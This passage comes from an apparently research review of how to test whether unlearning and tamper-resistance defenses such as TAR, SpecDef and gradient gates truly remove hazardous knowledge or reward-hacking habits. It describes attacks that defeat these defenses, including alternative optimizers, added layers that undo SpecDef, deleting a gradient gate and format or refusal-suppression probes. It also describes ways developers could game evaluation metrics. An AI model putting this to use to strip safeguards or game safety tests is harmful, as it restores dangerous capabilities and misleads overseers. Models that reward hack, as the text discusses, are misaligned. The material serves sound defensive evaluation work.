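Most of the listed attacks stay close to training. Two of the 20 attacks in the first row used the same kind of text, learning rates and batch size as the simulated attacks and differed only in running for 1,000 steps. Two of the six with a new optimizer used schedule-free AdamW, a variant of the optimizer used in training. The lists for chemistry and cybersecurity are much the same, and all five attacks on TAR's refusals trained every weight with AdamW. Other teams vary their attacks even less. Chen and colleagues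 call the mixture of forgotten and harmless data their most aggressive attack, but all three of their attacks ran AdamW for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001.

A bigger departure doesn't always make a stronger attack. Qi and colleagues broke TAR without giving up AdamW, mainly by lengthening the warm-up.

An attack also stops being held out once developers train against it. An early version of TAR failed against an attack that alternated between training on harmless and hazardous text, which raised accuracy back to 63.9%. After the team added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulation, the 1,000-step version raised accuracy to only 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. The change improved resistance, but the 28 attacks still include this type, so not all of them are held out.

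None of the 28 attacks changes the training objective, whereas the successful attacks in the survey of 15 defenses did. For reward hacking, the objective may matter more than the optimizer. A developer's later training would probably reward the model for its scores on tasks, but nearly all the tests described here train it to imitate text. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest that methods that slow training could protect against reward hacking, but they didn't test this.

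### What different optimizers measure

AdamW largely ignores the size of the gradients, so shrinking them all does little to stop it. But it doesn't measure curvature, so its steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply.

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the averaged gradient into $USV^{\top}$, just as SpecDef factors a weight matrix, and then discards $S$, which holds the strength of each direction. The update is $UV^{\top}$ times the learning rate. A few strong directions therefore can't dominate the update, which helps if a defense has made the gradient very uneven. The learning rate still sets the length of the step, so Muon can overshoot when the loss is steep.

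Sophia and AdaHessian divide the step for each weight by an estimate of how sharply the loss curves along that weight, so they take longer steps where the loss is flat and shorter ones where it curves sharply. Either optimizer might therefore get out of a flat region in which AdamW at a low learning rate hardly moves. They differ mainly in how they estimate curvature. AdaHessian's method needs extra computation, so its step counts understate how much compute it uses relative to AdamW.

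Their weakness is that they look at one weight at a time. Consider two losses with two weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\tfrac12\bigl(100x^2+y^2\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_2=\tfrac12\bigl(100(x+y)^2+(x-y)^2\bigr).$$

Both losses are 100 times steeper in one direction than in another. In $\mathcal{L}_1$ the second derivatives are 100 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, and dividing each weight's gradient by its second derivative reaches the minimum in one step. In $\mathcal{L}_2$ the steep direction mixes the two weights. Both second derivatives are 101, so dividing by them is the same as changing the learning rate, and reducing the error to a tenth of its starting value takes 116 steps.

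An optimizer that used all the second derivatives, including the one that links $x$ and $y$, would solve both problems in one step. But for a model with 8 billion weights, the full table of second derivatives would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, so practical optimizers have to approximate it. A defense can put its steep directions where the approximation misses them.

### Results on earlier defenses

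Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked six defended models with Muon, Sophia and AdaHessian, each at three learning rates, with a budget of 765 steps. The table gives the average number of steps to reach 60% on WMDP-bio, using one learning rate for each new optimizer and AdamW's best rate from the earlier sweep. In the table, RR is circuit breaking.

| Model | AdamW, best rate | Sophia, 0.000005 | AdaHessian, 0.000003 | Muon, 0.00005 |
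|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10 | 26 | 60 | 190 |
| RepNoise | 30 | 40 | 55 | 410 |
| RR | 23 | 36 | 70 | 383 |
| RMU | 23 | 46 | 76 | Mostly not within 765 |
| NPO | 40 | 60 | 140 | Not within 765 |
| GradDiff | 50 | 73 | 313 | Not within 765 |
| TAR | 66 | 86 | Collapsed | Not recovered, some runs collapsed |

Sophia undid every defense within 86 steps, and AdaHessian undid all but TAR. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that these optimizers are often more effective than Adam against earlier defenses. That is true when Adam uses a low learning rate, at which most of the defenses had held. But no new optimizer beat AdamW at its best learning rate on any of these models, so in this experiment, testing with held-out optimizers revealed no weakness that a learning-rate sweep would have missed. The AdamW runs come from a separate experiment, so small differences between the columns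 mean little.

Held-out optimizers would be more useful for testing a defense whose developers had already trained it against AdamW over a wide range of learning rates. TAR comes closest, although its biology simulation used only two rates. It collapsed in all nine runs with AdaHessian, and a tester who tried no other new optimizer might have concluded that its resistance generalizes. Fine-tuning with Sophia recovered the knowledge at the lowest rate, but every run at four times that rate collapsed too. Testing with a single held-out optimizer at a single rate would probably have missed the weakness.

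Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the earlier defenses mostly create flat regions, which would explain why they failed against optimizers that lengthen their steps there. They found no large singular values of the kind SpecDef creates in the models' weights, and during failed attacks, RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff had small gradients and a loss that hardly changed. To test the conclusion, the team applied a weak version of SpecDef's rescaling ($\alpha=10$) to seven defended models that had resisted recovery for 510 steps. Six then recovered in 23 to 196 steps on average, while the seventh, TAR, recovered in some runs and collapsed in at least one. The rescaling also cut the undefended model's recovery time from 100 steps to 20, so it acted at least partly like a higher learning rate.

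The team also asked whether noisy gradients were causing the resistance. Each step uses a small random batch, and a defense could make the batches disagree so much that the steps cancel out. Averaging over more examples made little difference for most defenses, but it did help against the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. With 160 examples per step, that model passed 60% in about 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, where it had earlier failed to recover. Using more examples per step only changes a setting, which is the mildest kind of departure from training, though the lower step count partly reflects the extra data in each step.

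### Checking that the optimizer can attack at all

As with learning rates, a failed attack is evidence for a defense only if the optimizer works on an undefended model. At its two lower learning rates, Muon raised the undefended model's score from about 48% to 52% after 765 steps and 54% after 653 steps. All six defended models also stayed below 60% at those rates, so these runs can't be used to judge the defenses.

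Each optimizer needs its own learning-rate sweep, because a rate that suits one can be useless for another. At 0.00002, Sophia destroyed the TAR, NPO and GradDiff models within 60 steps, while Muon at the same rate left all three at or below 30% after 765 steps.

Several of the attacks in TAR's tests may have been too weak to be informative. The SGD and Adadelta runs used the same two learning rates as AdamW, 0.00002 and 0.00004. AdamW moves each of the model's 8 billion weights by about the learning rate $\eta$, so its whole step has a length of roughly $\eta\sqrt{8\times10^9}$, or about $90{,}000\,\eta$. A plain SGD step has length $\eta\lVert g\rVert$, where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length of the gradient, so it matches AdamW's only if the gradient's length is about 90,000. Momentum, which accumulates past gradients, typically lengthens the SGD step by at most a factor of ten. TAR's gradients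 were unusually large at the start of an attack, so SGD may have had some effect, but it probably trained the model far less than AdamW did. Adadelta normally runs with a learning rate near 1, so those runs look weak too.

The undefended Llama model in TAR's experiments couldn't have shown whether an attack was useless, because it had nothing to relearn and would have scored well either way. A better control is a model that can still improve, such as one treated with a weak unlearning method or a reference model that never saw the hazardous data.

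Resistance to relearning is also meaningful only if the defense removed knowledge. Chen and colleagues added random noise to many of the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lowered its accuracy on questions about cyberattacks only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The model had kept nearly all its knowledge, so their harmless-data attack had almost nothing to recover. Accuracy fell by another 2.7 points during the attack, so a metric that counts only this change would rate the noise as more resistant than their own unlearning method.

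### Optimizers against SpecDef

SpecDef, which inflates some directions in a layer and cancels the change in the next, held up much better than the earlier defenses. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied it to the Llama model unlearned with ELM and tested it with the same new optimizers. The table gives the average steps to recovery at the best rate tested, or the outcome if the runs collapsed.

| SpecDef strength $\alpha$ | AdamW | Muon | Sophia | AdaHessian |
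|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 26 | 316 | 36 | 60 |
| 1,000 | Collapsed at four of five rates, some runs at the other | 140 | Collapsed | Collapsed at two of three rates, some runs at the other |
| 10,000 | Collapsed | Collapsed at two of three rates, some runs at the other | Not reported | Collapsed |
| 100,000 | Not reported | Collapsed | Not reported | Not reported |

Testing with a held-out optimizer such as Muon can reveal a weakness that AdamW misses. At a SpecDef strength of 1,000, AdamW broke the model at nearly every learning rate, and a developer testing only AdamW might have stopped there. Muon recovered the knowledge without breaking the model in 140 steps, less than half as many as it needed without SpecDef. The developer would have had to increase the strength about a hundredfold before every Muon run collapsed.

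Sophia and AdaHessian did worse, even though they measure curvature. In a network small enough for Rosati, Zeng and colleagues to compute all the second derivatives, SpecDef put most of the new curvature in the terms that link different weights. An optimizer that treats each weight separately misses those terms, as in $\mathcal{L}_2$.

The construction also explains why Muon eventually fails. The previous layer makes the compensating layer's inputs up to $\alpha$ times larger, so a small change to the compensating layer's weights can change the output up to $\alpha$ times as much. Muon limits how far a step goes in any one direction, which probably explains why it tolerates a larger $\alpha$ than AdamW. But when $\alpha$ is large enough, keeping the steps small enough requires a learning rate too low for the model to learn anything.

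### Optimizers that ignore the scale of the weights

In theory, a function-preserving rescaling should have no effect on some optimizers. The best known of these is natural gradient descent, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix $F$, which measures how sensitive those probabilities are to small changes in the weights.

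When the developer replaces $\theta$ with $\theta'=A\theta$, the Fisher matrix becomes $F'=A^{-\top}FA^{-1}$, and the gradient becomes $A^{-\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. A natural gradient step on the rescaled model is then

$$\theta'-\eta F'^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')=A\bigl(\theta-\eta F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the step on the original model, rescaled afterward. It does not contain the preconditioner $P$, which changed the speed of ordinary gradient descent. The result also covers SpecDef if one compares the deformed model with the original model plus a layer that does nothing.

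Real implementations lose this property. A model that allows such a rescaling can change its weights in some directions without changing its outputs, so $F$ has no inverse. Implementations therefore add a small number $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which is called damping. In the original weights, the damped step on the rescaled model is

$$\theta-\eta\bigl(F+\lambda A^{\top}A\bigr)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

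and the scale has come back through $A^{\top}A$. If the developer multiplies one weight by 10 and divides another by 10, the damping becomes 100 times stronger for the first and 100 times weaker for the second. Making $\lambda$ smaller reduces the effect, but it also makes the computation more vulnerable to rounding errors.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran a small test of natural gradient on a network that had to separate 200 points lying on two intertwined spirals. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. They searched for the best settings separately before and after applying SpecDef.

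| Optimizer | Accuracy before SpecDef | Accuracy after SpecDef |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 62.4% | 58.9% |
| Newton's method | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| KFAC | 83.5% | 61.6% |
| AdaHessian | 79.5% | 64.8% |
| Adam | 80.6% | 64.8% |

Newton's method uses the full matrix of second derivatives, and KFAC approximates natural gradient one layer at a time. Natural gradient fails the validity check because it barely learned the task even before SpecDef was applied. This may be partly because the search tried no damping below 0.1 for natural gradient. That lowest value worked best before SpecDef, while KFAC did best with 0.001. The test therefore doesn't show whether natural gradient with less damping would get past SpecDef. KFAC's result is more informative, since KFAC learned the task well before SpecDef and poorly afterward.

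The team's theoretical explanation is less convincing for exact methods. The team argues that SpecDef slows even exact Newton's method, because the rescaling makes curvature change faster from place to place, which worsens the bound on the number of steps. But the calculation above also works for Newton's method, with second derivatives in place of $F$. Wherever the inverse exists, the exact steps on the rescaled model are the original steps rescaled, so the method takes the same path even though the bound is worse. Damping and rounding errors are more likely reasons for the failures, and an attack on a model with billions of weights would face both.

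### An attacker who knows the construction

The only attack that undid strong versions of SpecDef used knowledge of how it works. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that rewriting the model in this way is always possible and put a limit on its cost. Let $n$ be the number of weight matrices and $M$ the largest singular value in any of them. For any whole number $k$, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

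$$M^{1/k}\quad\text{by adding at most}\quad (k-1)\,n\ \text{layers},$$

without changing the model's outputs. If $M$ is a million, then $k=2$ brings it down to 1,000 and $k=3$ to 100. The developer can raise $M$ by a factor of a thousand in a few seconds, but the attacker's answer is only a few more layers per matrix.

They tested the bound by applying SpecDef to a single layer of the ELM model. Relearning needed one added layer to work again at $\alpha=10^5$, two at $10^6$, and three at $10^9$. These results fit a threshold on the $(n+1)$th root of $\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of added layers. Relearning succeeded whenever this root was 316 or less and failed when it was 1,000.

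The attack takes more compute if SpecDef covers the whole model. For a 360-million-weight model with every layer deformed, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger at $\alpha=10^5$ and ten times larger at $10^7$, and at the higher strength each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This would inconvenience a hobbyist but matter little to a state. The extra compute is also an upper limit, because the team admits that an attacker who recognizes the added layers can cancel the change without enlarging the model.

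Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove their result only for methods that slow training by making the loss arbitrarily steep, though they apply it to any method that maximizes the time needed to learn unsafe behavior. By their own measurements, TAR, RepNoise and the other earlier defenses don't work that way, so the bound doesn't apply to these defenses, which failed for simpler reasons.

If a held-out optimizer recovers a behavior much faster than it teaches that behavior to a reference model, then slow recovery under the original optimizer was not due to removal. If every optimizer fails to recover the behavior, removal is still only one possible explanation. The strongly deformed ELM model failed to relearn under AdamW, Muon, Sophia and AdaHessian, but the ELM model without SpecDef relearned in a few dozen steps. How the runs fail is a better clue than the step count. A model that lacks the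 knowledge should learn slowly and keep working, while the deformed model usually collapsed within a few dozen steps.

Testing with new optimizers also can't make up for data missing from the test. A model edited only in weights that harmless text never activates, as Chen and colleagues describe, could withstand an attack that uses only harmless data, whichever optimizers the tester tries.

A tester who has only the weights may miss the one attack that works. Developers who want a meaningful test should therefore give testers a full description of the defense, including the simulated attacks and every optimizer used to choose the final model.

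## Criteria to add to relearning speed

Testing with more seeds, data and optimizers makes a step count more reliable, but it still can't distinguish removal from obstruction. Testers therefore also need measurements that differ between the two. Several exist, but each misses some kind of obstruction, and a developer can game any one of them by optimizing for it.

### Recovery as fast as a reference model's

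Judged by relearning speed alone, the best model in the BERT-Tiny experiment would be the one with random weights, which recovered last but had no other capabilities either. The noise that Tran and Woo mix into the weights pushes models toward that state, and with enough repetitions and no opposing term it would leave an untrained network.

A two-sided criterion avoids this by requiring the model to recover about as fast as a reference model. Much faster recovery suggests the model kept some of the knowledge, and much slower recovery suggests obstruction. The criterion can be applied to the BERT-Tiny experiment, in which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues scrubbed two of the four news topics, world news and business, by pushing the model's internal activity on those articles toward its activity on random articles about sports and science. They counted a model as recovered once it reached 75% accuracy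 and a loss of at most 0.5 on the scrubbed topics, and they used the fastest result from three learning rates.

| Model | Accuracy on scrubbed topics | Accuracy on kept topics | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four topics | 91.7% | 82.4% | 0 |
| Never trained on the news data | about 50% | 34.1% | 75 |
| Scrubbed (three seeds) | 53.4% | 96.3% | 252 |
| Scrubbed (one seed) | not listed separately | not listed separately | 280 |
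| The same model, rescaled with $\alpha=32$ | unchanged | unchanged | 25 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | 21.7% | more than 1,000 |

The scrubbed model took 252 steps to relearn, compared with 75 for the reference, so it would pass a test for slow relearning but fail a test for matching the reference. The query and key rescaling supports rejecting the model, because it made recovery 11 times faster without changing the outputs or internal activity.

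Rescaling might have sped up the reference too, but nobody tried it, so the gap between the reference's 75 steps and the scrubbed model's 25 doesn't show that the scrubbed model had kept some knowledge of the topics.

The reference is also a poor match because it didn't know the kept topics either. A better one would have learned sports and science but never world news or business. It might need fewer than 75 steps because it would already know how to sort news articles, or more because it would have learned never to answer with the other two topics. The rescaling result comes from one seed. Both versions recovered fastest at the highest of the three learning rates, so an even higher rate might have shortened either time.

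Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data can show whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge or teaches it. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn particular examples, which lowered accuracy on them to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the other images brought it back to nearly 100%. A model retrained without the forgotten examples stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so that training couldn't have taught the answers.

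A developer could game the two-sided criterion with the same rescaling. Recovery took 280 steps at a scale of 1 and 25 at a scale of 32. If recovery time changes gradually in between, some scale gives about 75 steps, and the scrubbed model would match the reference without having lost anything. The developer would need only the reference's recovery time and a few trial runs, which should take little compute because the team ran this experiment on a laptop.

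Such a match would probably hold for only one kind of attack. The rescaling probably has a weaker effect under Adam than under plain gradient descent, so a scale that produces a match under one optimizer should not do so under the other. A tester can therefore compare each model's fastest recovery across several optimizers, some of them held out.

The criterion also needs a clear gap between the reference and an unprotected model. In the rescaling test on the *Deep Ignorance* models, that gap was only one checking interval, so the test could hardly have rejected any model for relearning too fast.

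### Where a reference model comes from

*Deep Ignorance* filtered the training data, which gives the cleanest reference but requires training a second model from scratch. A company is unlikely to repeat its largest training run just to calibrate a test. It could instead train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, but their step counts may not carry over to large models.

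Another option is distillation, in which the developer trains a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new network receives only what shows up in those outputs. Distillation still takes a long training run, and any unwanted knowledge that remains in the outputs passes to the copy.

Reward hacking may be easier in this respect, because models often pick it up late, while training on tasks with flawed scoring. A copy saved before that stage could serve as a reference and would take almost no extra compute. Like the BERT reference, though, it would lack the useful skills from later training. A parallel run on the same tasks with the scoring flaws fixed would match better but take more compute. Pretraining data probably includes descriptions of cheating, so either reference would have some knowledge of the habit despite never having practiced it.

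### Learning harmless tasks at normal speed

A benign-learning control tests whether a protected model learns a harmless new task as fast as an unprotected one. This shows whether the protection slows all training. SpecDef should fail this test because it makes the loss steep regardless of the training data. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues write that they consider only control over all data distributions at once.

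A 2024 paper by Rosati and colleagues on immunization against harmful fine-tuning lists passing such a control as one condition for a good defense, and calls it trainability. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) also defines an immunized model as one that still adapts to benign tasks.

Their method, BECON, shows why passing says little about removal. It takes a batch of harmful examples, moves a copy of the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the loss on them, and penalizes the model for the improvement. With $\mathcal{L}_H$ as the harmful loss, the improvement is approximately

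$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{\text{pert}})\approx\rho\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert,$$

so the penalty makes the loss flat where a harmful fine-tuning run would start. Another part of the objective makes the curvature on harmful data more uneven. Both parts target the optimizer and leave open what the model knows. Nguyen and colleagues report that protected models largely keep their ability to learn downstream tasks. If so, BECON passes the control because its obstruction applies only to harmful data.

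An even more selective obstacle is the one that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, add after a model's last layer. It consists of two small fixed layers. Let $h$ be the vector of internal activity at one position in the text. The first layer computes

$$y=(hWh^{\top})\,h,$$

which only multiplies $h$ by a number $s=hWh^{\top}$. Since $yWy^{\top}=s^3$, the other layer can undo this exactly:

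$$h=y\,(yWy^{\top})^{-1/3}.$$

The developers build the matrix $W$ from directions nearly orthogonal to the activations $h$ on a set of harmful examples, so $hW$ is close to zero for those examples. Every term in the first layer's gradient contains $hW$, so that gradient nearly vanishes on harmful data.

This argument covers only the first layer. Together the two layers return $h$ unchanged, so they also pass gradients through unchanged, and ordinary training would still work. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a gate blocks the gradients. The gate is a rule that sets the gradient to zero whenever the ratio $\lVert hW\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ is below a threshold. An attacker who deleted the rule would get normal gradients back. Huang and colleagues exclude such attackers by assuming that the developer can protect this part of the model after release.

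Under that assumption, the gate protected the model completely in all six tested combinations of model and dataset. For example, fine-tuning an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples from the JailbreakBench benchmark raised the share of successful harmful requests from 1% to 74%. With the gate, it stayed at 1%. But on two of the three datasets, the attack used the same 100 examples that the developers had used to build the gate. The gate blocked the gradients from all of them, so the attack had almost no way to change the model.

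Harmless training would go on nearly as usual. On JailbreakBench and one other dataset, the gate let through the gradients of every harmless example. On the hardest dataset, it let through 79% for a Qwen model and 69% for the Llama model. These rates don't measure learning speed, but a model that receives every gradient from harmless data should learn at a normal pace. It would pass a benign-learning control even though nothing had been removed from it. Comparing it with a reference model would reveal the gate, because an ordinary model learns from 100 harmful examples and the gated model doesn't learn from them at all.

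Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues proposed a distribution-specific version of curvature control in July 2026. If such a method confines the steepness to hazardous data, it should pass the control test too.

A model could also pass the control if it is tested only on tasks far from the behavior. A model that learns French poetry at normal speed may still be unable to learn harmless virology. The control should therefore include closely related tasks, such as ordinary biology for hazardous biology or honest solutions to programming tasks for reward hacking. On these tasks, the model should be compared with the reference model, since actually removing hazardous biology may slow the learning of related harmless biology.

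### Probes that need no training

Testers can also look for the behavior without changing the weights. Obstacles to training can't interfere with such a test, and if the test doesn't reveal the answers, the model can't learn them from it.

Changing the format is one of the simplest probes, and it was enough to raise the score of TAR's first release from chance to above 45%. In the chat format the model mostly started with ordinary sentences, so Qi and colleagues had to take its choices from the full answers instead of from the probabilities of the option letters.

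A tester can also put a few solved questions into the prompt. They should come from another subject, so that they show the model the format without giving it the knowledge under test.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of three open models, compares how well safeguards preserve refusals of harmful requests under tampering that needs no training. One model came from pretraining designed for safety, and another had a safeguard that ruins the model under harmful fine-tuning. The testers changed the instructions and the beginning of the model's answer, or suppressed the internal activity associated with refusing. Harmful answers increased substantially. A safeguard that acts only when someone trains the model does nothing against this tampering.

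This result concerns the model's willingness to answer, though, and a model that refuses usually still has the knowledge. A successful probe refutes a claim that the knowledge is gone, but if the claim is that refusals survive fine-tuning, the probe only shows that an attacker has an easier route than fine-tuning.

A probe's failure to find hazardous knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The Llama model unlearned with ELM scored below guessing and still recovered quickly. Qi and colleagues recommend trying some reasonable variations in format but acknowledge that nobody can try them all. Developers who know which variations will be tested can also train against them. TAR's second release passed the format check but lost much of its knowledge of harmless biology. That loss may result from hiding the hazardous knowledge more thoroughly or from deleting it crudely, and the probe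 can't distinguish the two.

To probe for reward hacking, evaluators could tell the model about a flaw in the scoring and see whether it exploits the flaw. A capable model that had never cheated might also do so, particularly if the prompt seems to invite it, so the result needs to be compared with the reference model's.

### How far an attack gets

A tester can give the attack a large budget and record the highest score it reaches while the model still works, rather than the time it takes. This suits a developer who wants to know how dangerous skilled attackers could make a model, whether or not it already contained the knowledge. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight GPT-OSS models, fine-tuning them to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity and comparing the results with those of other models.

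The level reached is less sensitive than relearning speed to obstacles that only delay recovery. For example, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled a classifier, and all versions had the same outputs at the start and trained for 500 steps.

| Scale $s$ | Median steps to 70% accuracy | Accuracy on test articles after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85.3% |
| 0.05 | 51 | 80.0% |
| 0.02 | 306 | 83.1% |
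| 0.015 | more than 500 | 66.0% |
| 0.01 | more than 500 | 31.4% |

Between $s=1$ and $s=0.02$, recovery time grew 300-fold, while final accuracy fell by about two points. A tester who looked only at final accuracy would have correctly rated these two versions as equally weak. At $s=0.01$, the delay was longer than the budget, so accuracy was close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, and the model looked almost as if it couldn't learn the task. A bigger budget moves this boundary to a smaller $s$ but doesn't remove it.

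An obstacle that makes every run collapse also passes, because no working model ever reaches a high score. SpecDef at high strength and the self-destructing defenses both do this. If the attack data contain the answers, enough training steps will teach the material even to a reference model. All models then reach similar scores, so the test can't show whether a model had retained the material. The tester should record the reference model's score at several budgets, and draw conclusions about retention only from budgets at which the reference is still well behind an unprotected model.

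Even a reference model would probably learn to reward hack quickly, so the gap between the models might close very early. It would be more useful to measure how often the model cheats after a long run of the developer's planned training, without any effort to encourage cheating.

### General ability before and after the attack

Measuring general ability before the attack shows whether the defense has damaged the model, in which case slow relearning may only mean that the model learns everything badly. The measured damage depends heavily on the benchmark. On MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10, Qi and colleagues found that the score for TAR's second release fell from 6.8 to 5.3. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 56.1% to 24.9%, and the first release scored only 3.4%.

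Measuring the quality of a model's text after the attack exposes defenses that obstruct relearning by destroying the model. Huang and colleagues compared their gate with RepNoise on two models and three datasets. In three of these six cases, they gave no result for RepNoise after the attack because the model's text had deteriorated so badly. Without such a check, a model that writes nonsense would get a low score for harmful answers and look very safe.

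Collapse alone doesn't prove obstruction, because a high enough learning rate can ruin an undefended model too. The tester should run the same attack on the reference model. If only the defended model collapses, the defense is the likely cause.

These measurements do not detect obstacles as selective as the gate. Accuracy on ordinary instructions was the same with and without the added layers, at 66% for Qwen and 60% for Llama. General ability also stays intact after the blocked attack, because the attack hardly changes the weights.

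A developer can game the check by training on harmless text similar to the benchmark. This preserves the benchmark scores, but the model can still get worse at other tasks, as happened with TAR. Evaluators should therefore withhold some tasks from the developer until the final test, preferably tasks that require writing several coherent sentences.

### Looking inside the released model

Some criteria can be measured without running a relearning attack. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the weights of the original and unlearned classifiers predicted how well the unlearned one resisted relearning. But a developer can increase that distance without unlearning anything. Multiplying the query weights by 32 and dividing the key weights by 32 moves the weights a long way, but in the BERT experiment it made the model relearn faster, so a distance criterion would have scored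 the less resistant version higher.

A tester can also train a simple classifier, called a probe or decoder, to read the hidden information from the model's internal activity. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues did this for the two scrubbed topics, using a scale on which a perfect reading would score 0.69. The decoder scored 0.457 on the last layer before scrubbing, 0.115 after it, and 0.140 on an untrained network with random weights. By this measure, the scrubbed model's last layer held less about the topics than the untrained network did, yet the rescaled version recovered in 25 steps, while the untrained network needed more than 1,000. The decoder can't detect the rescaling because rescaling leaves the internal activity unchanged.

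### Why zero information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

The decoder detects only what a simple classifier can read. The ideal measure would be the mutual information between a model's internal activity and the right answers, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, and in that case no decoder of any kind can read the answers from the activity.

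Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that even this ideal measure can't certify slow recovery. A certificate would use the measured information to set a minimum number of steps for every attack of a specified kind. That minimum has to hold for all models with the same measured value. Their one-weight model with $a=0$ carries no information about the answer, yet it recovers in a single step. The minimum for zero information can therefore be at most one step, and every model that hasn't already recovered needs at least one step anyway.

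The one-weight model is artificial, but the same thing happens in the last layer of a real network. Suppose the layer computes

$$z=W\phi(x)+b,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the activity that the earlier layers produce for input $x$. A developer sets $W$ to zero, so that $z$ equals the constant $b$ for every input and contains no information. The derivative of $z$ with respect to $W$ depends only on $\phi(x)$, which hasn't changed. Training can therefore use the features from the earlier layers exactly as before. The classifier at $s=1$, which recovered almost at once, started with a constant output of this kind.

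If a developer filters a random sample of hazardous documents out of the training data, the model's weights contain no information about that particular sample. They may still contain a lot about the subject, since harmless documents can cover much of it.

The measure can also fail in the other direction, because a model can hold all the information and still relearn as slowly as one that holds none. Suppose a model's output is its single weight $\theta$, which starts at zero. It trains on one hazardous example, whose answer $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and then on 99 harmless examples with the answer 0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-Y)^2$, the hazardous example moves $\theta$ to $0.1\,Y$, and each harmless example shrinks $\theta$ by 10%.

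The table shows an attack that trains on the hazardous example at a learning rate of 0.01 until the loss falls to 0.3.

| Training order | Final weight $\theta$ | Information about $Y$ | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous example last | $0.1\,Y$ | 1 bit | 15 |
| Hazardous example first | about $0.000003\,Y$ | 1 bit | 26 |
| Hazardous example left out | 0 | 0 bits | 26 |

The sign of $\theta$ gives the answer in the first two rows, however small the weight is. The model that saw the hazardous example first still takes exactly as long to recover as one that never saw it, so it would pass the two-sided criterion. But an attacker who thought to read the sign wouldn't need to train at all. Real weights have limited precision, so information stored in a weight this small would eventually be lost to rounding.

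The team tested whether order matters in a real model by moving a fixed block of training on one task to different positions in a longer stream of other text. Pythia-160M generally recovered the task faster when the block came later. The effect was large for classifying news and small for a text-generation task. They didn't measure the information in these models, so the experiment supports only the claim about order.

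Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that a guarantee also has to constrain how the model changes during the attack. It would need to limit the progress any permitted attack can make at every point along its path. One ingredient might be the tangent kernel, which describes how far a small gradient step can move the model's outputs. Measuring it only at release isn't enough, because it changes during training. Its overall size is also a poor guide to speed, since rescaling the scrubbed BERT model roughly doubled the kernel's size but made recovery 11 times faster.

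They do derive a bound from the kernel, but it limits how long an attack can take. If every step is sure to close at least a fraction $\eta\mu$ of the remaining gap in the loss, then shrinking the gap from $\Delta_0$ to $\delta$ takes at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{\log(\Delta_0/\delta)}{-\log(1-\eta\mu)}\right\rceil$$

steps. With $\eta\mu=0.1$, for example, 22 steps are enough to reduce the gap to a tenth. A tester could use such a bound to prove that a model is easy to attack, but never that it is hard to attack.

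Zero information does guarantee that a decoder can't read the answers from the internal activity of a model that nobody trains further. This may be the more relevant guarantee for a developer whose main worry is that a habit will reappear in deployment. It holds only for the layer and the kind of input that the tester measured, and TAR's first release shows how much a model's answers can change with the format of the question.

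## Putting the criteria together into an acceptance test

Each criterion misses some kind of obstruction, so an acceptance test has to combine several. The tester also has to choose the threshold and the attacks before seeing results, because choosing them afterward can make almost any model pass.

### The test in order

The tester begins by writing down the claim and fixing the threshold, the step budget and the definition of a broken model. Qi and colleagues point to residential safes as an example. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or more time. Similarly, a claim about relearning might state that fine-tuning for up to 2,000 steps on up to 1,000 texts, with any of four named optimizers, does not raise the model's score above 40% on held-out questions unless the model also loses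 a tenth of its general ability. A claim of removal must instead state that the model relearns about as fast as a named reference model under every attack in the test.

Next, the tester chooses two models to compare with the candidate: the reference model and a weakly unlearned model that can still recover some of what was unlearned. The tester has to search for good settings separately for each attack on each of these two models.

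The tester runs the attacks on these two models before testing the candidate. An attack that teaches neither of them anything is too weak to count. The two models must also differ clearly in recovery time. Repeated runs of the reference show what range is normal. If the reference recovers in 140 to 180 steps, a candidate that needs 60 has probably kept some of the knowledge, and one that needs 600 is probably obstructed.

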